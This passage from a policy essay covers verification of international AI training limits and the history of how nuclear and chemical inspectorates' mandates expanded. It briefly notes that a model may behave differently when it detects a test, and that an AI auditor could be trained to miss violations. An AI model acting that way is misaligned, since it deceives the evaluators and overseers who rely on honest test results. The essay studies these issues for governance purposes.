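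Some of the hardware could also give the inspectorate more power than its mandate suggests. Engineers could build a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a digital licence confirming compliance. Whoever issues the licences could switch off the chip by withholding them, so an inspectorate that issued them could enforce rules without having the legal power to do so. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the inspected state issue its own licences while inspectors only watch. The second arrangement is clearly better for a government worried about outside authority.

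### Keeping secrets while proving compliance

Inspectors who repeat a training run need a computer that can read the weights, data and code. The designs are therefore meant to give the computer access to all of this material while showing people only the result of the check.

Some commercial chips already support one method, called confidential computing. Each side encrypts its information and lets only one program decrypt it, after both sides have read the program's code. The hardware runs the program, prevents anyone from observing it as it runs, and signs the result to prove where it came from. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method widely now for commercial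 models.

He does not trust it with state secrets, because the companies that designed it weren't trying to stop a great power. Its record supports his distrust. For 2024, Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind from Intel and its competitor AMD. A hardware flaw may also be impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

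Devices outside the chip are easier to replace and examine. Both sides could agree on the design of a power meter or network recorder, take a random sample apart, and physically limit what the rest can transmit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The recording would be raw evidence of how a company used its chips, but inspectors would need other checks to decide whether the declared work was genuine and legal.

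For the most sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. During training, the inspected company's site produces cryptographic commitments, which act as digital fingerprints of its files. The company later sends the files themselves to the neutral site, where a computer confirms that they match the commitments and runs the agreed tests. Only the result leaves the building, so the inspectors' tests can stay secret as well as the company's files. This matters if, for example, the tests contain dangerous knowledge about biological weapons.

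Restricting the answers to yes or no protects large secrets better than small ones. Each answer carries one bit of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 16 trillion bits, so a million answers could carry only a tiny fraction of it. But a training method that fits on three pages fills about 70,000 bits, so a million answers could leak all of it if somebody had rigged the tests to do so. The inspected side would have to limit the number of tests as well as the length of each answer, and check the code of any test it was allowed to see.

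Fixed tests also give inspectors no way to follow up a suspicion. Human inspectors could design new tests as they learned more, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues consider using AI agents as auditors because an operator can erase an agent's memory afterwards. It is unclear when such agents will be reliable enough, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not trained the auditor to miss something.

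Military computing is even harder to supervise. A government can do forbidden training at military sites if a treaty exempts them, but including them would bring inspectors into places where it has good reasons to keep foreigners out. Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment. They also want research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could examine before the owner moved them to an undisclosed place. The secret location would give the owner some protection from attack, but the monitoring devices would have to travel with the container and remain trustworthy out of the inspectors' sight.

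Nobody has shown that such a system works between hostile governments. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a verification system. Gargiulo and Kulp have since done this, but only for power readings on one chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) refers to a set of recordings in which training is hidden among declared inference, which is closer to what an inspector would face. A neutral data centre would need much tougher tests, because a country could lose the model itself if security failed.

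### When inspection reaches ordinary buildings

As the ceiling falls, a forbidden run looks less like an industrial project. The table again assumes 40% of maximum speed for 100 days.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100 chips needed | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | A very large industrial site |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | A data centre with a large cooling plant |
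| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Probably a building with cooling units like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.29 MW | About three 12-metre containers |
| 10^23 | 29 | 0.03 MW | No distinctive sign; the equipment fits in a small room |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four would prohibit training above a ceiling, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Most were not AI data centres, but an inspector looking for hidden chips has to consider them all. Lowering the ceiling from 10^26 to 10^24 would therefore multiply the number of places to consider by 20 or 30, not counting ordinary commercial buildings that could hide a few containers.

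A fixed ceiling weakens as methods improve, so states that began at 10^26 might have to lower it. At the central estimate of a 2.7-fold improvement each year, it would have to fall to 10^25 after about 2.3 years and 10^24 after 4.6. Harack and colleagues think a good verification system would take roughly that long to build. If states set the ceiling and started building the system at the same time, a system designed for giant data centres could be ready about when the forbidden runs no longer needed them. Harack and colleagues allow for this by assuming that their system must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

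A reliable chip registry would make supervising smaller clusters less alarming. Inspectors who know where every AI chip went don't have to search every building, and they can monitor a cluster of 290 chips the same way as one of 29,000. But many more owners would come under supervision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, including those of universities and fairly small companies with no plans to build frontier AI.

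Koopmanschap and Barten leave the consumer chips in personal devices out of their analysis. Harack and colleagues warn that the best chips for video games are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might have to monitor them or limit their abilities at the factory. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to computing jobs that occupy thousands of AI chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on consumer hardware. They accept that verification cannot keep a given ability out of reach forever, but think it can gain time to prepare defences.

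Critics claim that supervision must reach everywhere someone could build dangerous AI. How far that extends depends on the ceiling set for training compute. At 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would need to cover large industrial sites and search for hidden ones. As the ceiling falls from 10^25 to 10^24, they would also need to cover ordinary data centres and other commercial buildings. They would need to cover homes only if dangerous training became possible on consumer equipment, whether on one machine or on thousands linked over the internet.

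### Rules on release, use and research

Governments may care more about what a model can do than about how much compute went into it. The access they would need depends on which activity they restrict.

**Testing before release.** Inspectors have to confirm that the model a company submitted for testing is the one it later released. A cryptographic commitment to the weights can show this without revealing them, if the hardware is secure. This check requires deeper access than counting chips, but only at companies that release frontier models. The tests themselves are less reliable, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and researchers cannot yet prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

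**Limits on use.** Customers will probably notice if a company violates a treaty by offering a forbidden model to the public, but a ban on running the model at all requires inspectors to account for every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a very secure data centre and monitoring it closely. This can't work for a model that people have already downloaded. Enforcing a ban on certain uses, such as planning a cyberattack, requires checking what people type and what the model answers. Many AI companies already do this with automated filters, but foreign inspectors would need proof that the filters covered everybody. Harack and colleagues are most pessimistic about rules for AI in weapons, which they expect to remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

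**Automated AI research.** A limit on using AI systems to build better AI systems would raise the same problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers filters that search for research in the questions and answers passing through a model, and chips that run only approved models. It notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but people write many of the questions, so an inspector who reads them is often reading someone's private work. Small AI systems are also easy to copy and may run on consumer hardware.

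A ban on people researching better training methods would need the most intrusive inspections. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight of these chips running at 40% of maximum speed can do that much computing in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world.

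Inspectors would have to watch AI researchers, who Scher estimates may number in the tens of thousands. He lists 28 possible measures, without endorsing them all. They include interviews, monitoring software on work computers, official review of papers before publication, undercover operations, and international search warrants for homes and files, possibly approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. He prefers whistleblowers and automated checks that send only suspicious cases to a human. He warns that governments could misuse some measures for political repression and excessive surveillance.

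Some of these powers have precedents in national law. American law makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, and the government can stop an inventor from publishing a patent application that threatens national security. But Americans elect the government that holds those powers. An international inspectorate that could read researchers' files would be close to what critics of global control fear, even if it only wrote reports. A narrow mandate to verify compliance with a rule would do little to reassure scientists whose computers it searched.

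Restricting only the largest training runs avoids most of this, but the limit weakens as research continues. Scher thinks a lasting halt would have to cover research as well as compute. Inspectors could detect some of that research by watching larger clusters, which are easier to see. Some methods that work on eight chips fail at scale, and researchers need those clusters to find out which ones.

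Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, doubt that every verification problem has a technical solution. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. The Acheson committee's advisers reasoned similarly about nuclear plants in 1946. Under a monopoly, inspectors would not have to separate legal from illegal training at many competing companies, because any large training run outside the joint laboratory would be illegal. But they would still have to look for hidden chips, and governments would have given up their own development of advanced AI to reduce inspections.

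## How the mandates of nuclear and chemical inspectorates changed

Critics of AI supervision expect an inspectorate's mandate to grow, and some supporters are counting on it. Belfield expects the first institutions to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". Baker advises states to start with an incomplete verification system whose powers they can extend quickly once they are willing.

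How an inspectorate's mandate grows matters a great deal for sovereignty. An expansion that applies only to states that accept it is much like a new treaty. But if a majority can add a power, or officials can read it into the existing text, a state may end up under a body that it never agreed to. The IAEA, the CTBTO and the OPCW have all changed since states founded them, but in different ways.

### From single reactors to whole countries

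When the IAEA began work in 1957, its main task was to spread peaceful nuclear technology. Its founding Statute allowed it to apply safeguards (the accounting and inspections that show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use) only if it had supplied the material or equipment, or if the states concerned asked it to.

The Statute also requires the agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". This clause is subject to the rest of the Statute and to the agreements a state has signed, so a state can't use it to refuse an inspection it has already accepted. States had stronger protection from the rule that inspectors needed an agreement with a country before they could inspect anything there.

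The first safeguards, in 1959, covered three tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor. In 1961 the agency's governing board adopted standard rules for small reactors. India and the Soviet Union opposed them, and India argued that inspections would fall on poor countries that needed outside help while the nuclear powers escaped them. The Soviet Union changed its position in 1963. By 1968 the board had extended the rules to large power stations, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Each extension changed only the standard terms, which applied to a country once it signed an agreement, often because a supplier would not otherwise sell it a reactor.

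The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty led to a much larger expansion. It required members without nuclear weapons to sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. States negotiated the standard text of these agreements in 1970 and 1971. Each country consented to this requirement by joining the treaty.

In those negotiations, according to Baker, Japan wanted especially strict rules against disclosing what inspectors learned, and the main uranium producers opposed inspections of mines. The final text allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs. According to an IAEA report that Baker quotes, states would once have regarded unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". In the same report, the agency found no substantiated case since 1970 in which it had leaked confidential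 safeguards information. That is encouraging for companies that fear inspectors, although it is the agency's own account.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Under the comprehensive agreements, inspectors checked what a state had declared and had very limited means to look for anything else. Iraq had such an agreement and still ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The programme became known only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Baker lists Iran, Libya and Syria as other countries that built secret nuclear facilities under such agreements.

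The IAEA first made more use of its existing agreements. It concluded that they allowed it to ask for the designs of new plants earlier and to wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 1992 its board also reaffirmed a right to special inspections of undeclared places, which the agency had hardly used. A year later the agency demanded access to two suspected sites in North Korea, which refused. No legislature had to ratify these changes. Critics warn about this kind of growth by interpretation, though the agency could point to wording that states had accepted twenty years before.

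Wider access needed new consent from states, so in May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can add to its comprehensive agreement. A state that accepts it must declare uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a nearby location or by other means. It can also ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or knowledge that would help somebody build a bomb.

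Early drafts would have let inspectors take samples almost anywhere and for any purpose. Governments worried about the intrusion and whether their constitutions allowed it, so the negotiators narrowed the text.

The need for consent slowed adoption of the protocol. Baker observes that the agency could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. In 2021, 24 years after the board approved it, the protocol was in force in 132 states that also had a comprehensive agreement. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy rules out any additions to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, repeating the complaint about two classes of state. Iran applied the protocol provisionally, stopped in 2021 and has restricted inspectors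 further since 2025.

Officials also gained some discretion without a new agreement. The IAEA used to treat similar plants alike everywhere, but over roughly the past fifteen years it has increasingly planned inspections around its assessment of a whole country. From 2012 Russia objected that the staff had developed this approach without proper approval from member states. It also feared that intelligence from unfriendly governments would influence which countries received more inspections. The director-general answered with two detailed reports, and the practice continued. An AI inspectorate that had to interpret unexplained chip time would probably face similar pressure.

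### A Saudi nuclear programme without the protocol

Almost thirty years after the board approved the Additional Protocol, a country can still refuse it while planning to enrich uranium. On 22 July 2026 the US government announced a civil nuclear agreement that would let Saudi Arabia build reactors with American technology and enrich uranium, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. This agreement omits the Additional Protocol, which President Joe Biden's earlier plan had included. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment when it signed a similar agreement in 2009.

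The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated bilateral inspections. These appear to cover only a limited number of sites where Americans and Saudis work together, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The association, a Washington advocacy group, considers the missing protocol the most serious weakness of the deal. Saudi officials have said they would match any Iranian nuclear weapon, and the same equipment can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb.

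Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, called the inspection terms of a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory" (Murphy, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, 18 November 2026). Saudi Arabia has recently accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the IAEA can inspect the facilities the country declares. US lawmakers had not yet approved the deal when Grossi spoke and could still demand changes.

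The IAEA cannot impose the Additional Protocol on Saudi Arabia, and the United States, the agency's most powerful member, has chosen not to make it a condition of nuclear supply. The limit that states set in 1997 therefore still holds. As a result, inspectors will have weaker means of finding a hidden plant in a country that has openly discussed wanting nuclear weapons.

### A sensor network that leaves judgement to states

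Governments gave the CTBTO much less authority. The 1996 test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In the meantime, a preparatory commission has built the monitoring system.

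Around 300 stations detect waves in the ground, the sea and the air, or collect radioactive particles. They send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which shares the raw data and its own analysis with all member states. A small country therefore receives the same readings as a nuclear power, and an estimate of where an explosion happened, before it decides for itself what happened. Baker reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Its verification budget was about $100 million in 2020, while the IAEA's was about $150 million in 2022.

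The CTBTO can send inspectors only after the treaty enters into force, and only if at least 30 of the 51 states on its executive council agree. During the negotiations, China wanted a higher threshold and the United States a lower one. Inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The host may restrict access to sensitive sites within it, but each site can cover no more than four square kilometres, and all of them together no more than 50 square kilometres.

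Host countries are also protected in practice because the monitoring stations are on their territory, so they can withhold the data. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian military test site, several Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. His legal argument was reasonable because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was not in force, but other governments lost the readings when they most wanted them.

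The commission took on one notable new task after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, when its members jointly agreed to share data with tsunami warning centres. The instruments that detect nuclear explosions can also detect undersea earthquakes. The decision gave the commission another use for its data but no new power over anyone.

### Why the US Senate rejected the test ban

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. Approval required 67 votes, and the treaty received 48, with 51 against. International authority seems not to have been the main obstacle, since on that point senators should have found the treaty fairly easy to accept.

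Most of the opponents' arguments were about the ban itself. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and they doubted that computer simulations and laboratory experiments could keep its warheads reliable for decades. They also thought other countries could cheat. A state can muffle a small nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and shortly before the vote the press reported that the Central Intelligence Agency could not monitor the smallest Russian tests precisely enough. Opponents also pointed to the 30 votes required for an inspection, a rule that would protect Russia and China from unwanted visits as well as the United States.

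Party politics contributed. The treaty had waited two years when the Republican leadership suddenly scheduled a vote, eight months after the Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial. Sixty-two senators, including some who later voted against the treaty, signed a letter asking for a delay.

The narrow mandate did not reassure senators who thought the country might need to test nuclear weapons again, and it made the treaty look weaker to those who worried about cheating. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if some senators feared losing the lead in AI to China and others feared that China would cheat.

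In 2001 President George W. Bush's administration stopped funding preparations for on-site inspections but continued to help pay for the network of monitoring sensors. It evidently saw value in the data even without the treaty, and the sensors required few concessions.

### Inspectors in private factories

American objections to foreign inspectors are not absolute either. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends OPCW inspectors into private plants whose owners are not suspected of anything. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, although Congress added restrictions in the law that put it into effect. The main association of American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty. Its members had helped work out the inspection rules, and they would have lost exports if the United States had not joined.

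Some chemicals with ordinary uses can also be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas. Companies therefore declare certain chemicals and plants to their governments, which pass the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Before the COVID-19 pandemic, OPCW inspectors made about 240 industry visits a year.

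The rules limit the burden on business. For the plants that pose the least risk, inspectors give five days' notice and stay no more than 24 hours unless the host agrees to extend the visit. No country has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year, however many such plants it has. These limits most help countries with large chemical industries, such as the United States.

The convention's most intrusive provision is the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 states on the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an accuser would need 30 votes to start an inspection.

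Since the host cannot refuse the inspection, its main protection is managed access. It may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to a test for banned chemicals. It may also limit inspectors to a proportion of the rooms, which they choose at random. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

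This works well when inspectors can get the evidence they need without seeing secrets. A laboratory can test a sample for nerve agent without learning how a company makes its medicines. At a data centre, inspectors could count chips with every screen turned off, but they would still need trusted hardware to check what the chips were computing.

An inspectorate's power can shrink through disuse, even if nobody amends the treaty. No state has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. A state that requested one might have to reveal how it got its information, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could face a request in return. Each year without a request probably makes the first one harder to make, because it would look like a more extraordinary accusation.

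Member states have also kept control over the OPCW's leadership. In April 2002 the United States called a special session to dismiss its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, for alleged mismanagement. Bustani believed the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which could have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The case is worrying for anyone who hopes for impartial inspectors, but it counts against the fear that governments could not remove an international body's officials.

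### The vote on naming perpetrators

The best evidence for the critics comes from Syria. In 2014 the OPCW's director-general set up a fact-finding mission, with the Syrian government's agreement, to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. The mission was not authorized to say who was responsible, so in 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW investigation that was. The investigators usually blamed the Syrian military, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. In November 2017, after they had blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

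Eleven states, including Britain and the United States, then asked for a special session of the OPCW's members, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify perpetrators, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). China, India, Iran, South Africa and the Philippines joined Russia and Syria in voting against. The members had already rejected five amendments from opponents of the British text.

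The decision needed a two-thirds majority, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reported. Only votes for and against counted, so 71 of the 106 were enough. Another 26 states abstained, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). If abstentions had counted, the proposal would have failed, with 82 votes in favour instead of the 88 required. The 82 supporters were also fewer than half of the organisation's 193 members.

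The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, treats Syria differently from other countries. In Syria, OPCW staff must try to identify those responsible wherever the fact-finding mission has found that a chemical attack likely happened and the joint investigation has not already reported on it. They do not need the government's permission. Elsewhere, the director-general can help identify perpetrators only if the state where the attack happened asks.

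Russia's case against the decision appears in Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The convention gives no part of the OPCW the power to say who violated it.
2. The members' conference can use only the powers that the convention gives it.
3. A new function therefore needs an amendment to the convention.
4. Only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and attribution is an important part of that power.
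5. The decision also imposes obligations that states did not accept when they joined.

Russia could have blocked the change under either procedure it preferred. An amendment fails if a single state votes against it, and Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

Supporters relied on existing clauses of the convention. The conference may decide on any matter within the treaty's scope, act to promote its object and purpose, and review compliance. The staff must also report doubts about compliance that they cannot resolve. On this reading, identifying perpetrators was a new way to do a job states had already given the organisation.

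Russia's fifth point seems weak, because members already had a duty not to use chemical weapons and the decision added no new duty. Its first three points deserve more weight. Investigators had worked for four years on the understanding that they could not assign blame. If a clause about promoting the treaty's purpose can authorize them to do so, it is hard to say in advance what else it could authorize. The supporters may well have been right about the law, and it was useful to know who had gassed civilians. But a state that joined in 1997 could not have predicted this change from the convention's list of tasks.

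### What the decision led to

In November 2018 OPCW members approved money for the new investigators. The review conference that followed ended without an agreed final document (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). The OPCW had usually tried to work by consensus, which had become much harder.

The vote had given the investigators a new task, but Syria refused to cooperate or let them into the country, so they had to rely on interviews, samples that others had collected, satellite images and outside experts. By January 2026 they had published five reports that identified perpetrators in seven cases, blaming Islamic State for one attack and government forces for the others, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. In the latest report, they found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped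 a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 named people, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court would require.

In April 2021, in response to the findings, the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions (Oman Observer). They had never done this to a member before (Newsday), although Article XII of the convention had always allowed the conference to suspend a state's rights (Arms Control Association, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). In November 2023 the members agreed on collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023).

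In seven years, the organisation went from finding out whether an attack had happened to naming the attacker, and its members then imposed a penalty. This is close to the drift Kratsios warned about. But member states voted for the later steps, and the staff never gained the power to punish anyone. The penalty was also mild, as Syria remained a member with all its obligations, and the suspension did not stop anyone from keeping hidden weapons.

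The suspension of Syria's rights was also reversible. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated with inspectors. On 9 July 2026 the executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW. In May 2026 its experts had found dozens of bombs and rockets that Assad's government never declared. They reached those weapons because the new government consented, after years of votes had failed to get them there.

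Russia has lost influence in the OPCW. In 2023 it missed re-election to the executive council by one vote, and on 24 November 2026 it failed again with 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Its invasion of Ukraine probably explains this better than the dispute over Syria. In TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative, complained that a bloc with more than a third of the council's seats can change the convention's provisions "as it wishes". On those figures he exaggerates, because the council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and a third of its members can only block decisions.

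A large enough majority of the whole membership can go further and interpret the prohibition itself. In December 2021 the members voted 85 to 10 that police may not use aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system. Russia, whose forces had pumped such a drug into a Moscow theatre during a hostage crisis in 2002, opposed the decision. In 2019, however, the members added Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals by consensus, and included chemicals that Russia had proposed.

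American officials could learn from Russia's experience. The United States was even more isolated in the February 2026 vote on the UN's AI panel, and it could be outvoted just as easily in an AI body with similar voting rules.

### Which changes needed consent

The table covers the main changes to what the three bodies do. It leaves out Syria's suspension, because the members already had that power.

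| How the change happened | Change | Did it apply to states that objected? |
|---|---|---|
| Each state had to accept | IAEA safeguards extended to large plants, 1964–68 | No |
| Each state had to accept | Comprehensive IAEA agreements, from 1971 | No, unless the state had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Each state had to accept | Additional Protocol, 1997 | No |
| The state concerned agreed | OPCW fact-finding in Syria, 2014 | No |
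| All members agreed | CTBTO data for tsunami warnings, from 2005 | Nobody blocked it |
| All members agreed | Novichok agents added to the OPCW's list, 2019 | Nobody blocked it |
| Officials used existing powers more widely | IAEA environmental sampling and earlier design information, 1990s | Yes, if they had comprehensive agreements |
| Officials used existing powers more widely | IAEA planning by country, 2010s | Yes |
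| Majority vote | OPCW staff may name perpetrators, 2018 | Yes |
| Majority vote | OPCW members rule out certain drugs for police use, 2021 | Yes |

Four of the ten changes could therefore apply to a state that opposed them. That fraction does not imply a 40% risk for a future AI body. The count covers three organisations that people cite in the AI debate because they are well known and have lasted, and it leaves out inspectorates that collapsed or were never created. The changes are also connected, since Iraq's secret programme led to two of them and the war in Syria to two others. Counting the changes differently would give a different fraction.

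A mandate can grow over a member's objection, as one did over Russia's in 2018, so supporters cannot promise that it never will. But mandates do not always expand. Countries can still refuse the Additional Protocol, and nobody has used a challenge inspection. Expansion could look more common with a different choice of bodies, since ICAO's members, for example, voted to introduce compulsory audits.

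None of the three inspectorates has become a government, but that is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that each had an independent chance *p* of gaining the power to rule over its members. The probability that none of them did so would be

(1 − *p*)^3

which is still 5% when *p* is 63%. Three peaceful histories can't rule out a substantial risk. Confidence has to come mainly from the reasons these bodies stayed limited, such as their dependence on member states for money, staff and access.

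The IAEA gained access to new kinds of places in a state only after that state had agreed. The expansions that went ahead despite objections changed what inspectors did at places already open to them, how they chose where to look, and what their organisation could conclude. If an AI body developed in the same way, governments would keep most of their protection against the exposure of secrets but would have less protection against unwelcome findings.

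## Legal limits on a mandate and what they cost

The states that voted in 2018 to let OPCW staff name the users of chemical weapons relied on general clauses about the treaty's purpose and compliance. A government that wants to prevent an AI body's powers from expanding in this way can ask for tighter wording, a veto over changes or easy withdrawal. Existing treaties contain all these protections, but most of the protections slow inspectors down or limit what they can see. A government that fears both outside authority and foreign cheating therefore has to decide how much detection to give up.

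### How courts read a mandate

International lawyers use two doctrines to decide whether an organisation has a power that its treaty doesn't mention. The doctrine of implied powers gives it the powers it needs to perform its duties, while the doctrine of speciality denies it powers outside the purpose for which states created it.

The leading case on implied powers began in 1948, after attackers had killed several people working for the UN, including Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a responsible state for the harm to the victims as well as for its own losses. The Charter gives it no express power to claim for victims. The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) found the power anyway, in roughly these steps:

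1. The UN has to send people to dangerous places to do its work.
2. They can work independently only if they can rely on the UN for protection and do not depend on their own governments.
3. That protection includes claiming compensation on their behalf.
4. The UN has whatever powers are "essential to the performance of its duties", so it can make the claim.

The American judge disagreed in part. Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, accepted that the UN could claim for its own losses but not on behalf of the victims, writing that "Powers not expressed cannot freely be implied". He would imply a power only if the organisation needed it to use a power it expressly had. He argued that the victims' own governments could already claim for them, and that members could make an agreement if they wanted the UN to do so.

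The difference would matter for AI if a treaty let inspectors visit data centres to check a training ceiling but didn't mention chip factories. Under the majority's reasoning, the inspectors could argue that they needed factory records to do their job effectively, because without them they wouldn't know which chips were missing. Hackworth would probably have answered that they could use satellites and tips, and that access to factories needed a new agreement.

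The World Health Organization (WHO) tested the opposite doctrine in 1993, when it asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health. The court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). The last of the 22 functions in WHO's constitution is to take "all necessary action" towards its objective of better health, but even this did not persuade the court. The International Court of Justice (1996) reasoned that nuclear weapons have the same effects on health whether or not their use is legal. WHO could study and prepare for those effects, but its work did not depend on the legal question.

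The judges discussed both doctrines in the same paragraph and saw no contradiction, since an organisation can have implied powers as long as they serve its purpose. A government worried about an expanding mandate should therefore read the purpose clause even more carefully than the list of tasks. A broad purpose, such as reducing the risks of advanced AI, could make almost any power look essential. A body that exists to confirm that nobody trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would struggle to justify ruling on whether a smaller model is safe, because the model's safety has no bearing on how much compute was used to train it.

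Courts also consider an organisation's own practice when they interpret its treaty. A state that says nothing while inspectors stretch their powers may later find that its silence counts against it.

### A closed list and a veto over changes

Negotiators can leave less to interpretation by listing every task and adding that the body has no others. Under the Treaty on European Union, any power the members have not given the Union remains with them. This rule is not very reassuring, because the Union still has more power over its members than any other international organisation. But its treaties also give it very broad aims.

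Arms treaties list more strictly what inspectors may do. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, of two types, and only at sites the parties had declared. Baker explains that the two countries left the search for secret sites to satellites and their other national monitoring methods.

Limiting inspectors to a closed list of sites encourages cheating elsewhere. Baker finds no state that tried to divert a significant quantity of material from an inspected plant in about 50 years of comprehensive nuclear safeguards. The states that cheated built secret plants. According to experts he cites, the original negotiators left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report such plants, thought most countries could not build everything they needed unaided, and considered wider access politically unacceptable. They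 were wrong to trust the intelligence agencies, at least in Iraq's case. Negotiators who listed only large, declared data centres would be relying on the same assumptions about AI.

A state can also insist that nobody change the treaty without its consent. An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and then binds only the states that ratify it. The members have never amended the treaty. The same rule in an AI treaty would protect every member from new duties, but a ceiling on training would weaken each year while governments negotiated an amendment.

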